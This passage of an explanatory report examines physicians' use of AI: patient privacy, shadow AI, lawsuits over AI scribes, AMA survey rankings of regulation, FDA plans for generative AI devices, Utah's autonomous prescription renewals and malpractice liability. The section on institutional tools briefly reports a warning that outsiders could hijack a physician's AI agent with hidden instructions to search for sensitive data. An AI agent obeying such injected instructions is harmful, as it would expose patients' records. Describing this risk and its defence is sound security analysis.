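Now suppose her clinic has licensed a chat tool under a business associate agreement. She can normally paste in the same note, name included, because the company is handling it for the clinic as part of the judge's care. The underlying model may be the same. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* describes a HIPAA-compliant chat tool at Stanford Medicine Children's that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the public could also use in ChatGPT.

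The main difference is that the company now has obligations to the clinic. If the company has a breach, it must report it, and the clinic can work out which patients to warn. The clinic may also be able to review what its staff typed. Researchers at Stanford studied de-identified logs of 30,503 conversations. Such logs help a hospital investigate mistakes, but they are also another copy of sensitive information that the hospital has to protect.

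Licensing doesn't make every use proper. If the physician had no part in the judge's care and asked the tool to summarize his record out of curiosity, she would still violate his privacy.

A hospital can also avoid sending the information to a vendor. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital, subject to European privacy law, that runs an assistant entirely on its own servers. After a pilot, 1,028 people used it over five months. *Bridging the gap* recommends that hospitals host models locally or on secure servers they own, but notes that cost and technical demands often rule this out.

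### Unapproved AI in hospitals

Many health workers use AI that their employer has not approved, often called "shadow AI". Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools to hospitals, surveyed 518 US health professionals and administrators in December 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% of respondents had used an unapproved tool (15% among doctors), and another 40% appear to have encountered one without using it. One in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care.

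The true share of users is probably higher, since some people won't admit in a survey to breaking their employer's rules. But using an unapproved tool doesn't always expose patient information. For example, a physician can ask a public chatbot whether two drugs interact without revealing anything about a patient.

Surveys of health care leaders have produced more alarming figures. In a survey for Imprivata, which sells digital security, 72% of 250 leaders said AI tools or agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own) were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The 72% includes leaders who said this happened only occasionally (Brinsa, 2026, *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*). In another survey, 70% of 151 leaders had found a tool built with AI that was handling patient data without the IT department's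 knowledge (Pogorelec, 2026, *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*).

These figures suggest that many hospitals don't fully know where their patients' data goes. They don't measure how many physicians use unapproved AI, because a leader of a large hospital system could answer yes if only one employee used one such tool.

Physicians often turn to outside tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, half of respondents cited faster workflows as a reason. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson and Holmén, 2026) analyzed written answers from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians in the winter of 2023–24. Some asked unapproved AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis or a rare case, as they might ask a colleague. Physicians may need the most help with rare cases, but a few details are also most likely to identify the patient in those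 cases.

Petersson and Holmén conclude that hospitals can't rely on a ban alone. This seems right, particularly because a ban is hard to enforce on a physician's own phone. A good approved tool gives her less reason to use her personal account.

An unapproved AI tool can expose patient information without anyone intending it, as happened in Ontario, Canada, in September 2024. An AI notetaker made by Otter joined an online meeting in which hospital physicians were discussing seven patients. According to Brinsa, it joined through the calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It then emailed a summary and transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital learned of the breach from that email, and might not have noticed it if the notetaker had sent the summary only to the departed physician.

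### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Institutional tools have also led to privacy disputes. Since November 2025, patients have filed at least four lawsuits over hospitals' use of Abridge, the AI scribe in the Wisconsin trial. Their claims have not been proven in court. Abridge is widely used, so the number of lawsuits is not evidence that it is worse than its competitors.

The patient in the first case, Jose Saucedo, says a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego recorded his July 2025 appointment without his consent. He learned of the recording from his visit notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) also reports an allegation that Sharp falsely documented that patients had consented.

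In April 2026, three patients brought a similar case against two other California organizations (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). Becker's Hospital Review notes that Abridge signs business associate agreements with its health care customers. Such an agreement may satisfy HIPAA, which generally lets a hospital share information with a contractor for treatment without asking the patient. But California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so a hospital can comply with HIPAA and still break state law.

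*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports another suit in Pittsburgh, based on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. Hospitals could avoid most such claims by telling patients about the scribe and asking their permission before using it, whether or not regulators add new consent rules.

In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin reports that plaintiffs suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio allege that recordings of patient conversations went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products. One parent, whose children's care included mental health services, also says that nobody told her family about the AI scribe. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If they are true, asking permission to record would not have been enough, because a parent might accept a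 recording that helps write the note but object to training a commercial product on it.

Mental health visits are a particular concern because patients reveal so much in them. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that providers increasingly use AI to record these visits, and that patients and practitioners worry about privacy.

Patients may also have trouble finding out what an AI scribe recorded. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (August 2026) describes an early ruling in which a Washington judge compared the audio to a physician's handwritten notes. On that reasoning, a patient who thinks the AI misheard something can read the finished note but can't insist on hearing the recording.

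### Whether institutional tools deserve more trust

Physicians are right to trust institutional tools more with information that identifies a patient. A business associate agreement limits what the company providing the tool may do with the information, makes the company answerable for misuse, and gives the hospital a way to learn of a breach. A physician's personal account normally lacks these protections.

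But an agreement with a vendor doesn't make its software harder to break into, and institutional tools often handle far more information. A physician who pastes a note into her own chatbot exposes one patient's information, while an AI scribe may record every visit in a clinic. A breach at a company that serves many hospitals could expose more people than years of physicians pasting notes into chatbots. Institutional tools are safer for any given note, but their total risk could still be larger.

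That risk is likely to grow as hospitals let AI agents use records, billing and messages. In the Imprivata survey, 28% of organizations already used agents regularly and another 44% were testing them. Bettelheim reports that experts warn an outsider could take over a physician's agent by feeding it hidden instructions, then use it to search for sensitive information. Contracts offer little protection against such an attack, so the hospital would need to limit what each agent can access and for how long.

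The agreement may also allow uses of patient data that physicians don't expect. HHS advises the parties to specify whether the company may de-identify patient information. If the agreement allows this, the company can turn visit transcripts into data that HIPAA no longer protects. Raw audio is unlikely to qualify as de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, because voice prints are among the 18 identifiers that must be removed, but a carefully edited transcript could. Most physicians want privacy assurances from their practice and its records vendor before they adopt a tool. Those assurances would be more useful if they covered whether the company may reuse the data and how long it keeps recordings.

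The 42% of physicians who are concerned about institutional tools therefore have good reasons. The 71% who are concerned about outside tools are right to be concerned if they were thinking of patients' notes. For a general question, such as how to adjust a drug dose in kidney failure, the choice of tool hardly matters for privacy, so a physician can use whichever gives the more reliable answer.

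## Which regulations physicians want

In 2026 the AMA asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation. Most address problems such as what software companies may do with patients' data, whether the software works, and who pays when it fails. A contract that limits data use addresses only the first of these.

Two of the seven options concern "oversight", which has two meanings in debates about medical AI. It can mean a regulator reviewing a product before sale and tracking its performance afterward, or a physician checking the product's output, for example by correcting a draft note before signing it. The AMA's ranking question used the word only in the first sense, while much of the AMA's policy uses it in the second.

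### The ranking

The AMA asked physicians which kinds of regulation would make them trust AI more and be more likely to adopt it. The 1,419 physicians who answered ranked the options from 1 (most important) to 7. The AMA asked the same question in 2024 with five options. It did not publish average ranks for that year, but they can be calculated from the share of physicians who gave each option each rank.

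| Regulatory action | Average rank of seven, 2026 | Average rank of five, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 | not offered |
| Post-market surveillance, including reports of harm and technology audits | 3.4 | not offered |
| More oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the FDA | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| More requirements for payors' use of AI in judging medical necessity | 4.4 | 3.4 |
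| More requirements for patient consent | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| More requirements to disclose AI use to patients | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| *Any option, if physicians had no preference* | *4.0* | *3.0* |

A liability framework sets out in advance who pays when AI contributes to harm. Post-market surveillance means checking a product after it is in use. The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, and payors are the insurers and public programs that decide whether to cover care.

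If physicians had no preference among the seven options, each would average 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. On average, liability frameworks ranked one place better than that and disclosure 0.8 places worse. The averages would have run from 1.0 to 7.0 if all physicians had agreed, so the much narrower range means they disagreed a lot. The 0.1 gap between consent and disclosure could easily be due to chance, since only gaps of roughly 0.16 or more are unlikely to come from sampling error.

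Liability frameworks came out on top partly because 31% of physicians ranked them first, about twice the 14% expected by chance, and partly because the other 69% also ranked them fairly high. Their average rank among that 69% was about 3.9, compared with the 4.5 expected by chance.

### Why liability has not overtaken oversight

In 2024, 47% of physicians ranked FDA oversight of AI devices first, and the AMA's report that year called increased oversight the "number one" regulatory action. Liability ranked first in 2026, but it was not on the 2024 list, so the two surveys do not show whether it has overtaken oversight.

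Physicians already cared about liability in 2024. In another question in that year's survey, 82% said that not being liable for AI models' errors was important to their adopting a tool. If the AMA had offered all seven options that year, liability might well have come first.

Among the five options that appeared in both years, FDA oversight of devices still ranks first and oversight of other AI still ranks second. Their average ranks are worse mainly because physicians usually placed the two new options above them. In pairings of a new option with an old one, physicians preferred the new one about two-thirds of the time, which shows how much the list of options can affect the result. This share can be calculated from the new options' average ranks, which add up to 6.4. For each physician, the two ranks add up to 3 if the new options take the top two places, and the total rises by one each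 time the physician ranks an old option above a new one. Physicians therefore preferred the old option in an average of 3.4 of the ten pairings.

The 2026 list also divides support for regulators among more options, because post-market surveillance is a form of oversight too. Physicians who want tougher regulators now have three options, while those who worry about lawsuits have one. Liability is the only option for which the AMA published the share of physicians who ranked it first, so it is unclear whether the three forms of oversight together received more first-place rankings.

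### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA reviews AI only if it counts as a medical device, which generally means that its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law excludes most administrative software. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that, among other conditions, it doesn't analyze medical images and clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. This second exclusion relies partly on physicians to catch the software's mistakes, but in the trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training, incorrect suggestions still made their reasoning less accurate.

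The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agency does not currently review general-purpose chatbots. Dexcom says FDA review also doesn't cover the generative AI feature it added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users wellness advice. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the article, says most companies with generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to tasks such as administration. The FDA has also loosened its limits on which digital products count as wellness tools, though Friedman says it has not changed how it treats AI that counts as a device.

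Most of the AI that physicians use is therefore probably not subject to FDA review. In the AMA's 2026 survey, the six most common uses were research summaries, discharge instructions and care plans, visit documentation, chart summaries, replies to patients' messages, and translation. Help with diagnosis, which is the common use most likely to involve a medical device, came seventh at 17%.

Physicians ranked more oversight of AI medical devices above more oversight of other AI, even though the second would affect more of the tools they use every day. They may consider devices more dangerous, which is often true. They may also not know which of their tools the FDA has reviewed; the AMA did not ask whether they do.

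### How the FDA might test generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change in policy, according to the agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Binding requirements could be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance documents only several years later, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

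The FDA is considering a framework that would classify software's risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for what the software does: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. For example, software that shows a cardiologist a patient's risk of stroke gives information, while software that tells the patient to call an ambulance directs an action.

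According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), tools for patients may need stricter controls than tools for clinicians because patients are less able to recognize errors. This is consistent with the British experiment in which people without medical training failed to pick out the chatbots' correct suggestions.

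Generative AI is hard to test because users can type almost anything and the same question can produce different answers. The FDA has suggested assessing it somewhat as medical boards assess physicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes an exam covering clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behavior, communication, and performance across populations. Developers would then test the device in conditions closer to real care, for instance on past cases or in a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on real patients' data but nobody acts on its output.

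The second stage is essential. In the British experiment, the models did far better when researchers gave them the full case than when ordinary people used them. Testing the models alone would have missed that problem.

The FDA also suggests comparing a device with a panel of experts or with a median clinician. A device that only matches the median clinician does worse than about half of clinicians, so it could help a patient who would otherwise see nobody but harm one who would have seen a good specialist.

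A further difficulty is that many devices will depend on another company's general-purpose model. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, but an update to the model could change how the device behaves. The FDA proposes that model developers file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, so the proposal depends on developers having a commercial reason to cooperate.

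Covington notes that the FDA left important questions open, including which generative AI functions count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA has received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

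The AMA's proposals on generative AI call for "risk-based oversight". Almost everyone, including the Chamber, supports that in principle. It is harder to decide how much evidence a given risk requires, and a ranking of broad options can't show how much physicians would want.

### What post-market surveillance would collect

The AMA's option for post-market surveillance included reports of harm and audits, which catch different failures. Reports depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved. They would work if a pharmacist caught a wrong drug that an AI scribe had written down, but they would work badly for the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of episodes, because a physician who gets no alert has nothing to report. An audit could find such failures by comparing the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis.

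Audits need large samples when errors are rare. If an ambient scribe makes a dangerous error in 1% of notes, a reviewer who checks 100 randomly chosen notes against the recordings has a 37% chance of finding none (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 notes, the chance falls to 5%. A large hospital could manage that much checking, but a physician who practices alone probably couldn't, which is a good reason for developers or regulators to organize it.

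According to Lenz, the FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. A tool can get worse without anyone changing it, for example when a hospital starts to treat a different mix of patients. In September 2025 the FDA had already asked for advice on performance measures, data sources and what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The American Hospital Association replied that monitoring should focus on higher-risk devices and fit existing rules, and cited limited infrastructure and resources, 24x7 reports.

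It is unclear who would do this work. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University quoted by MedTech Dive, thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but she says from experience that "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. Physicians' high ranking of surveillance does not show that they support this trade. They ranked surveillance and FDA oversight as separate improvements, and the AMA did not ask whether they would accept less of one for more of the other. The trade would give patients earlier access to good tools but expose the first patients to more bad ones.

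Lenz writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, although earlier guidance allowed it, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. A pilot called TEMPO already does something similar by letting companies collect real-world data without the usual authorization before sale. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone.

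### AI in coverage decisions

Payors often require approval before they pay for a scan, drug or operation. The physician's office sends a request with supporting records, and the payor decides whether the care is medically necessary under its criteria. AI can extract the relevant facts from the records and compare them with the criteria. It can then approve the request, recommend a denial or pass the case to a human reviewer.

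Wrongly approving a request mainly costs the payor money, but wrongly denying one can delay or prevent treatment. A rule that let AI approve requests but required a physician to make every denial would therefore keep much of the speed gain and avoid most of the danger.

In June 2026, the AMA adopted the position that AI should not substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, this applies to "semiautonomous" systems as well as autonomous ones. The policy would accomplish little if a payor's physician had only a minute to sign each denial the software recommended. It would help more if the physician had to read the patient's record and the payor had to publish how often its reviewers overruled the software.

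The AMA also wants AI tools to explain their output and show the evidence behind it (Pierce, 2026, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). For coverage decisions, that could make appeals much easier. If a denial showed that the software had found no record of physical therapy, for example, the treating physician could send the missing notes.

Rules for payors' AI divided physicians sharply in 2024. 18% ranked them first, the second-largest share, but 41% ranked them last, by far the largest share. The AMA published only average ranks in 2026, which don't show whether physicians were still split. Physicians probably disagree because some, such as those who prescribe expensive drugs, constantly need payors' approval, while others, such as emergency physicians, seldom do.

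The question's wording may also have lowered the result. A physician can be angry about automated denials and still rank this option low, because rules for insurers would not increase her trust in her own AI scribe. The 4.4 is therefore a poor measure of how much physicians mind payors' use of AI.

In the 2026 survey, 43% of physicians who considered automated insurance pre-authorization relevant to their practice were already using it themselves or expected to within the year. If this leads physicians to submit more requests, payors may automate more of their reviews, so rules for payors could come to matter more than physicians' ranking suggests.

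### Telling patients and asking their permission

The two rules that directly concern patients came last, although patients generally say they want to know when their care involves AI. Some patients have sued hospitals over AI recordings that they say they never agreed to.

Disclosure means telling the patient about the use of AI, while consent also lets the patient refuse it. Neither makes a tool more accurate, so physicians had little reason to expect such rules to increase their own trust. Even a physician who supported all seven rules had to rank one last, so the low ranks don't show that physicians want to keep AI secret.

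Practical concerns may have contributed too. Physicians and their staff would have to do the explaining during visits that are already short. Some may also worry about how patients would react. The experiment with doctors' advertisements suggests they have some reason to, since mentioning AI lowered every rating.

Disclosure seems to have lost support since 2024, when it ranked half a place above consent. In 2026 the two were about level. The addition of liability and surveillance to the list doesn't easily explain this, because a longer list gives physicians no reason to change which of the two they prefer. The spread of AI may be one cause. When AI helps with charts, messages and research, telling patients about every use becomes a chore, and patients will stop reading a notice that appears on everything. Consent still clearly makes sense for particular uses, such as recording a visit.

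That suggests a more selective rule than the AMA's options. Patients should get a clear choice when AI records them or takes over a task they expect a person to do. A general notice would be enough when a physician uses AI to look up a guideline.

The AMA itself pushes for disclosure, but mainly by chatbot companies. According to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026), it asked Congress in April to require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and to ban companies from portraying them as licensed clinicians. It also wants the FDA to review chatbots whose output functions as clinical care. These rules would add almost no work for physicians, so supporting them is consistent with ranking disclosure last.

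### Where AMA policy goes beyond the survey

In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, adopted several positions on AI at its annual meeting in Chicago. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) summarizes them as calling for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage. The AMA has taken further positions since then, and only some of these correspond to an option in the survey.

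| AMA position | Closest option in the ranking question |
|---|---|
| A framework for clinical AI liability | Liability frameworks (first) |
| Audits of AI tools | Post-market surveillance (second) |
| Risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI | FDA oversight of devices (third) |
| FDA review of chatbots that provide clinical care | Oversight of non-device AI (fourth), in part |
| Physician review of coverage decisions | Rules for payors (fifth) |
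| Chatbots must identify themselves as AI | Disclosure to patients (seventh), in part |
| Physician oversight of AI used in patient care | None |
| No medical license for AI | None |
| Governance of AI agents | None |

The last position is from October, when the AMA published a governance framework for AI agents (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, a report from the AMA center that ran the survey, also covers the physician's role, specifically responsibility and accountability for patient care.

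The survey therefore does not directly support the AMA's most distinctive position, that physicians must oversee what AI does in patient care. Most physicians might well agree, but the position also protects their authority and income, so it would be useful to know how many support it and for which tasks. The AMA could find out by asking physicians which uses of AI, if any, they would allow without a physician's approval.

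### Autonomous prescribing in Utah

Utah is already piloting one such use, in which software from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a physician approving each renewal.

Supporters of the pilot argue that it improves access and lowers costs. Suppose a woman in a rural town takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She has four pills left, and her doctor's next opening is in three weeks. The software asks about her symptoms, her other medicines and whether she could be pregnant, then sends the renewal to her pharmacy the same evening. She avoids a gap in treatment, and nobody pays for a visit made mainly to renew a prescription.

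Renewing her lisinopril could be unsafe because of what she doesn't mention. The drug can harm a fetus, and it can raise potassium to dangerous levels in someone who also takes potassium supplements. A careful physician might order a blood test before renewing it, but a hurried one with 40 renewal requests in her inbox might approve it in seconds. A fair test would compare the software with the care patients really get, including when they run out of medicine.

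The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, criticized the pilot in The Salt Lake Tribune. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, Henry quotes his argument that technologies must be "safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight" and that physicians must be able to trust that someone has rigorously evaluated them first. An autonomous system could in principle meet these conditions. Utah could have physicians review a random sample of renewals, publish how often they would have refused them, and track how many patients end up in the hospital.

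Some AMA members want a stricter rule. A resolution submitted for the June meeting would commit the AMA to drafting model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care (AMA, 2026). It also calls for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes newer policy under which AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

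The disagreement is partly about whether a physician's approval is meant to prevent mistakes or to ensure that a person answers to the patient for every prescription. Evidence from Utah could show that approval is not needed to prevent mistakes with some drugs, but good results would not settle whether a person should be accountable. The view that approval is for preventing mistakes is more persuasive for routine renewals, since many patients already get little personal attention from a physician when they renew a prescription. But it justifies dropping that approval only if someone collects and publishes the evidence.

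Renewing a prescription without approval is at the autonomous end of the FDA's first axis whatever the drug is, but the possible harm, the second axis, varies greatly. A mistake with a steroid cream for eczema will rarely do serious damage. With the blood thinner warfarin, the right dose depends on regular blood tests, and a mistake can cause a fatal bleed. Utah could reasonably allow the software to renew the cream and still require a physician for the warfarin.

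## Legal liability for AI errors

If an AI tool renews a blood pressure drug for a pregnant woman and the drug harms the fetus, liability determines who has to pay compensation, and insurance determines whose money covers it. Accountability is the duty to answer for what happened, for example to the patient or a licensing board. These can fall on different people. A physician who approved the renewal might lose a lawsuit, her insurer might pay the entire award, and the state medical board might still investigate her.

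The AMA has asked physicians about liability and insurance, but not about accountability in this sense.

### What physicians told the AMA

In 2023 and 2024, the AMA asked physicians how important various conditions were to their adopting an AI tool. Two of the conditions concerned lawsuits.

| Condition | Important, 2023 | Important, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not held liable for errors of AI models" | 87% | 82% |
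| The physician's standard malpractice insurance covers the tool | 86% | 83% |

The five-point fall in the first row is larger than chance would usually produce, while the three-point fall in the second is borderline. Each condition still mattered to more than four in five physicians.

The AMA's 2026 report lists malpractice coverage among physicians' top requirements but gives no percentage. The figure can be at most 86%, the score of the second-highest requirement. The report does not mention the requirement that physicians not be liable for AI errors. The AMA probably asked about it again, since the list had 21 requirements in both 2024 and 2026.

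At least 65% of physicians in 2024 must have rated both freedom from liability for AI's errors and insurance against them as important, because 82% rated one important and 83% rated the other. A physician who could never be liable for AI's errors would hardly need the insurance. Physicians who want both may see insurance as a backup, or may not distinguish the two.

Physicians ranked "clear liability frameworks" first among regulations in 2026, but it is unclear what they had in mind. A law could be clear and still make physicians pay for every AI error. The 2024 answers suggest that they want protection as well as clarity, but the AMA did not ask how they would divide the cost among physicians, hospitals and developers. It also did not ask about the hardest case, in which the software made a mistake that the physician should have noticed.

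### How US law treats physicians, hospitals and developers

Malpractice law is mostly state law, so the details vary. To win, a patient must normally prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent physician would do in the circumstances, so a bad outcome alone does not prove malpractice. When AI contributed to a decision, the jury still judges the physician's conduct, including whether it was reasonable to rely on the software.

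A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing unsafe equipment or failing to maintain it. A patient could argue that a hospital was negligent in adopting a prediction model nobody had independently evaluated, as hundreds of hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model.

A patient can also try to sue the developer under product liability law, which covers defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information. Even where a court accepts that software is a product, a patient can rarely claim a manufacturing defect, because that means one item was made worse than the rest, and every copy of a program is the same.

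Patients could still bring claims over an AI product's design or warnings. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, says patients could have trouble getting information about how the product works, proposing a reasonable alternative design, and proving that the AI caused the harm.

Proving that a better design would have prevented the harm is especially difficult when software's quality is measured in percentages. Suppose a tool misses 20 of every 100 brain bleeds, and a better design would have caught five of those 20. A patient whose bleed the tool missed then has only a 25% chance of being someone the better design would have helped, and civil courts usually require her to show that this is more likely than not. An expert could settle the question by running the better software on her scan, but she would need access from the company that owns it, which may be a competitor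 of the tool's maker with no interest in her case.

Courts generally let manufacturers of drugs and medical devices meet their duty to warn by informing the physician rather than the patient. If courts apply the same rule to AI, a developer could shift much of the liability to physicians by telling them about its tool's weaknesses.

Developers can also protect themselves through contracts. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause takes a developer little effort to write, and it does not address whether a doctor could realistically have caught the error.

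A decision in one state does not settle the law elsewhere. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies the role of algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He thinks much depends on how courts divide responsibility when several parties built a system, and on how anyone can prove fault inside an opaque model. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School, also quoted by Medical Brief, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. But courts resolve issues one case at a time, and physicians have to decide now whether to use the tools.

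### When following or overriding AI leads to blame

In a 2019 JAMA article, W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan Law School and colleagues analyzed physicians' potential liability when using AI. They sorted cases by whether the AI was right, whether its advice matched the standard of care, and whether the physician followed it.

For example, a woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Her stroke risk is high, so the standard of care is to prescribe a blood thinner. An AI tool reviews her record and either recommends the drug or predicts a serious bleed and recommends against it.

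| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Physician's response | Result | Would the physician be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe (standard) | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
| Prescribe (standard) | Yes | Overrides | Stroke | Probably |
| Prescribe (standard) | No | Follows | Serious bleed | Probably not |
| Prescribe (standard) | No | Overrides | No injury | No |
| Don't prescribe (nonstandard) | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
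| Don't prescribe (nonstandard) | Yes | Overrides | Serious bleed | Probably not |
| Don't prescribe (nonstandard) | No | Follows | Stroke | Probably |
| Don't prescribe (nonstandard) | No | Overrides | No injury | No |

The patient is injured in four of the eight cases. In each of these, the physician's liability depends on whether she prescribed the standard treatment, regardless of whether she followed the AI. She can therefore be liable for overriding the AI when it recommended standard care, or for following it when it recommended nonstandard care.

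This gives physicians a legal reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. But a tool that only repeats the guideline adds little. The AI would help this patient most by correctly recognizing that she is an exception to the guideline, but that is also when following its advice feels most dangerous to the physician. If the AI is wrong, the physician will have to explain withholding a drug that nearly all of their colleagues would have prescribed.

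A physician's liability is least certain when she prescribes a drug despite an AI's correct warning of a bleed. The standard of care protects her in principle, but the jury will hear that a computer predicted the bleed and that she ignored it.

The standard of care can also change. If most cardiologists come to rely on such a tool and good evidence supports it, the standard may come to include following its warnings, and not using it could then be negligent. An AMA brief on state legislation lists physicians' liability for using AI, or for not using it, among its priorities. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues advised physicians to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it.

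The table covers AI that gives advice, but physicians mostly use AI for summaries and paperwork. If an ambient scribe writes that a patient has no drug allergies when he said he was allergic to penicillin, there is no advice to follow or reject. The physician who signs the note is responsible for its contents, and she is well placed to catch the error because she was in the room. Responsibility is harder to judge when a chart summary leaves out an allergy recorded nine years ago, because the summary is meant to save her from reading the whole chart.

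Bettelheim reports concerns that AI could misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge, leaving the doctor no chance to decide. The AMA has also raised the possibility that AI could make a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete lab results or outdated diagnoses, and that the physician may be unable to verify it. Under ordinary negligence rules, the physician has a good defense if a competent colleague would not have noticed the problem either, but may still have to go through a lawsuit to establish it.

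### How mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI

The legal analysis assumes that jurors will apply the standard of care consistently. Experiments suggest that what AI found also affects whom they blame.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had detected the abnormality. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* report the share of participants who sided with the patient.

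| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of each case. When the AI had found the abnormality, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than without AI in the bleed case, and 13 or 14 points higher in the cancer case.

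The radiologist did not clearly benefit when the AI had made the same mistake. The difference from the version without AI was not statistically significant for either the bleed (p = 0.33) or the cancer (p = 0.77). But those p-values imply that each group had only about 120 to 140 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the bleed, the data are compatible with the AI's agreement lowering support for the patient by nearly 20 percentage points.

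AI may prevent some of the mistakes that lead to lawsuits, so avoiding it isn't necessarily legally safer for a radiologist. In the brain bleed case, using AI raised the chance that a juror would side with the patient from 56.3% to 72.9%. But if AI reduced missed bleeds by more than 23%, fewer jurors overall would side against the radiologist, even if the AI had flagged every bleed she still missed.

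The researchers also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. They said that half of its positive findings were false when the AI had found the abnormality, and that only 1% of the scans it cleared were abnormal when it had not. AuntMinnie reports that this information helped the radiologist, more so in the bleed case. In the cancer case, support for the patient fell from 78.7% to 73.1% when the AI had found the tumor and from 63.5% to 56.4% when it had missed it. With groups of this size, either change could be due to chance.

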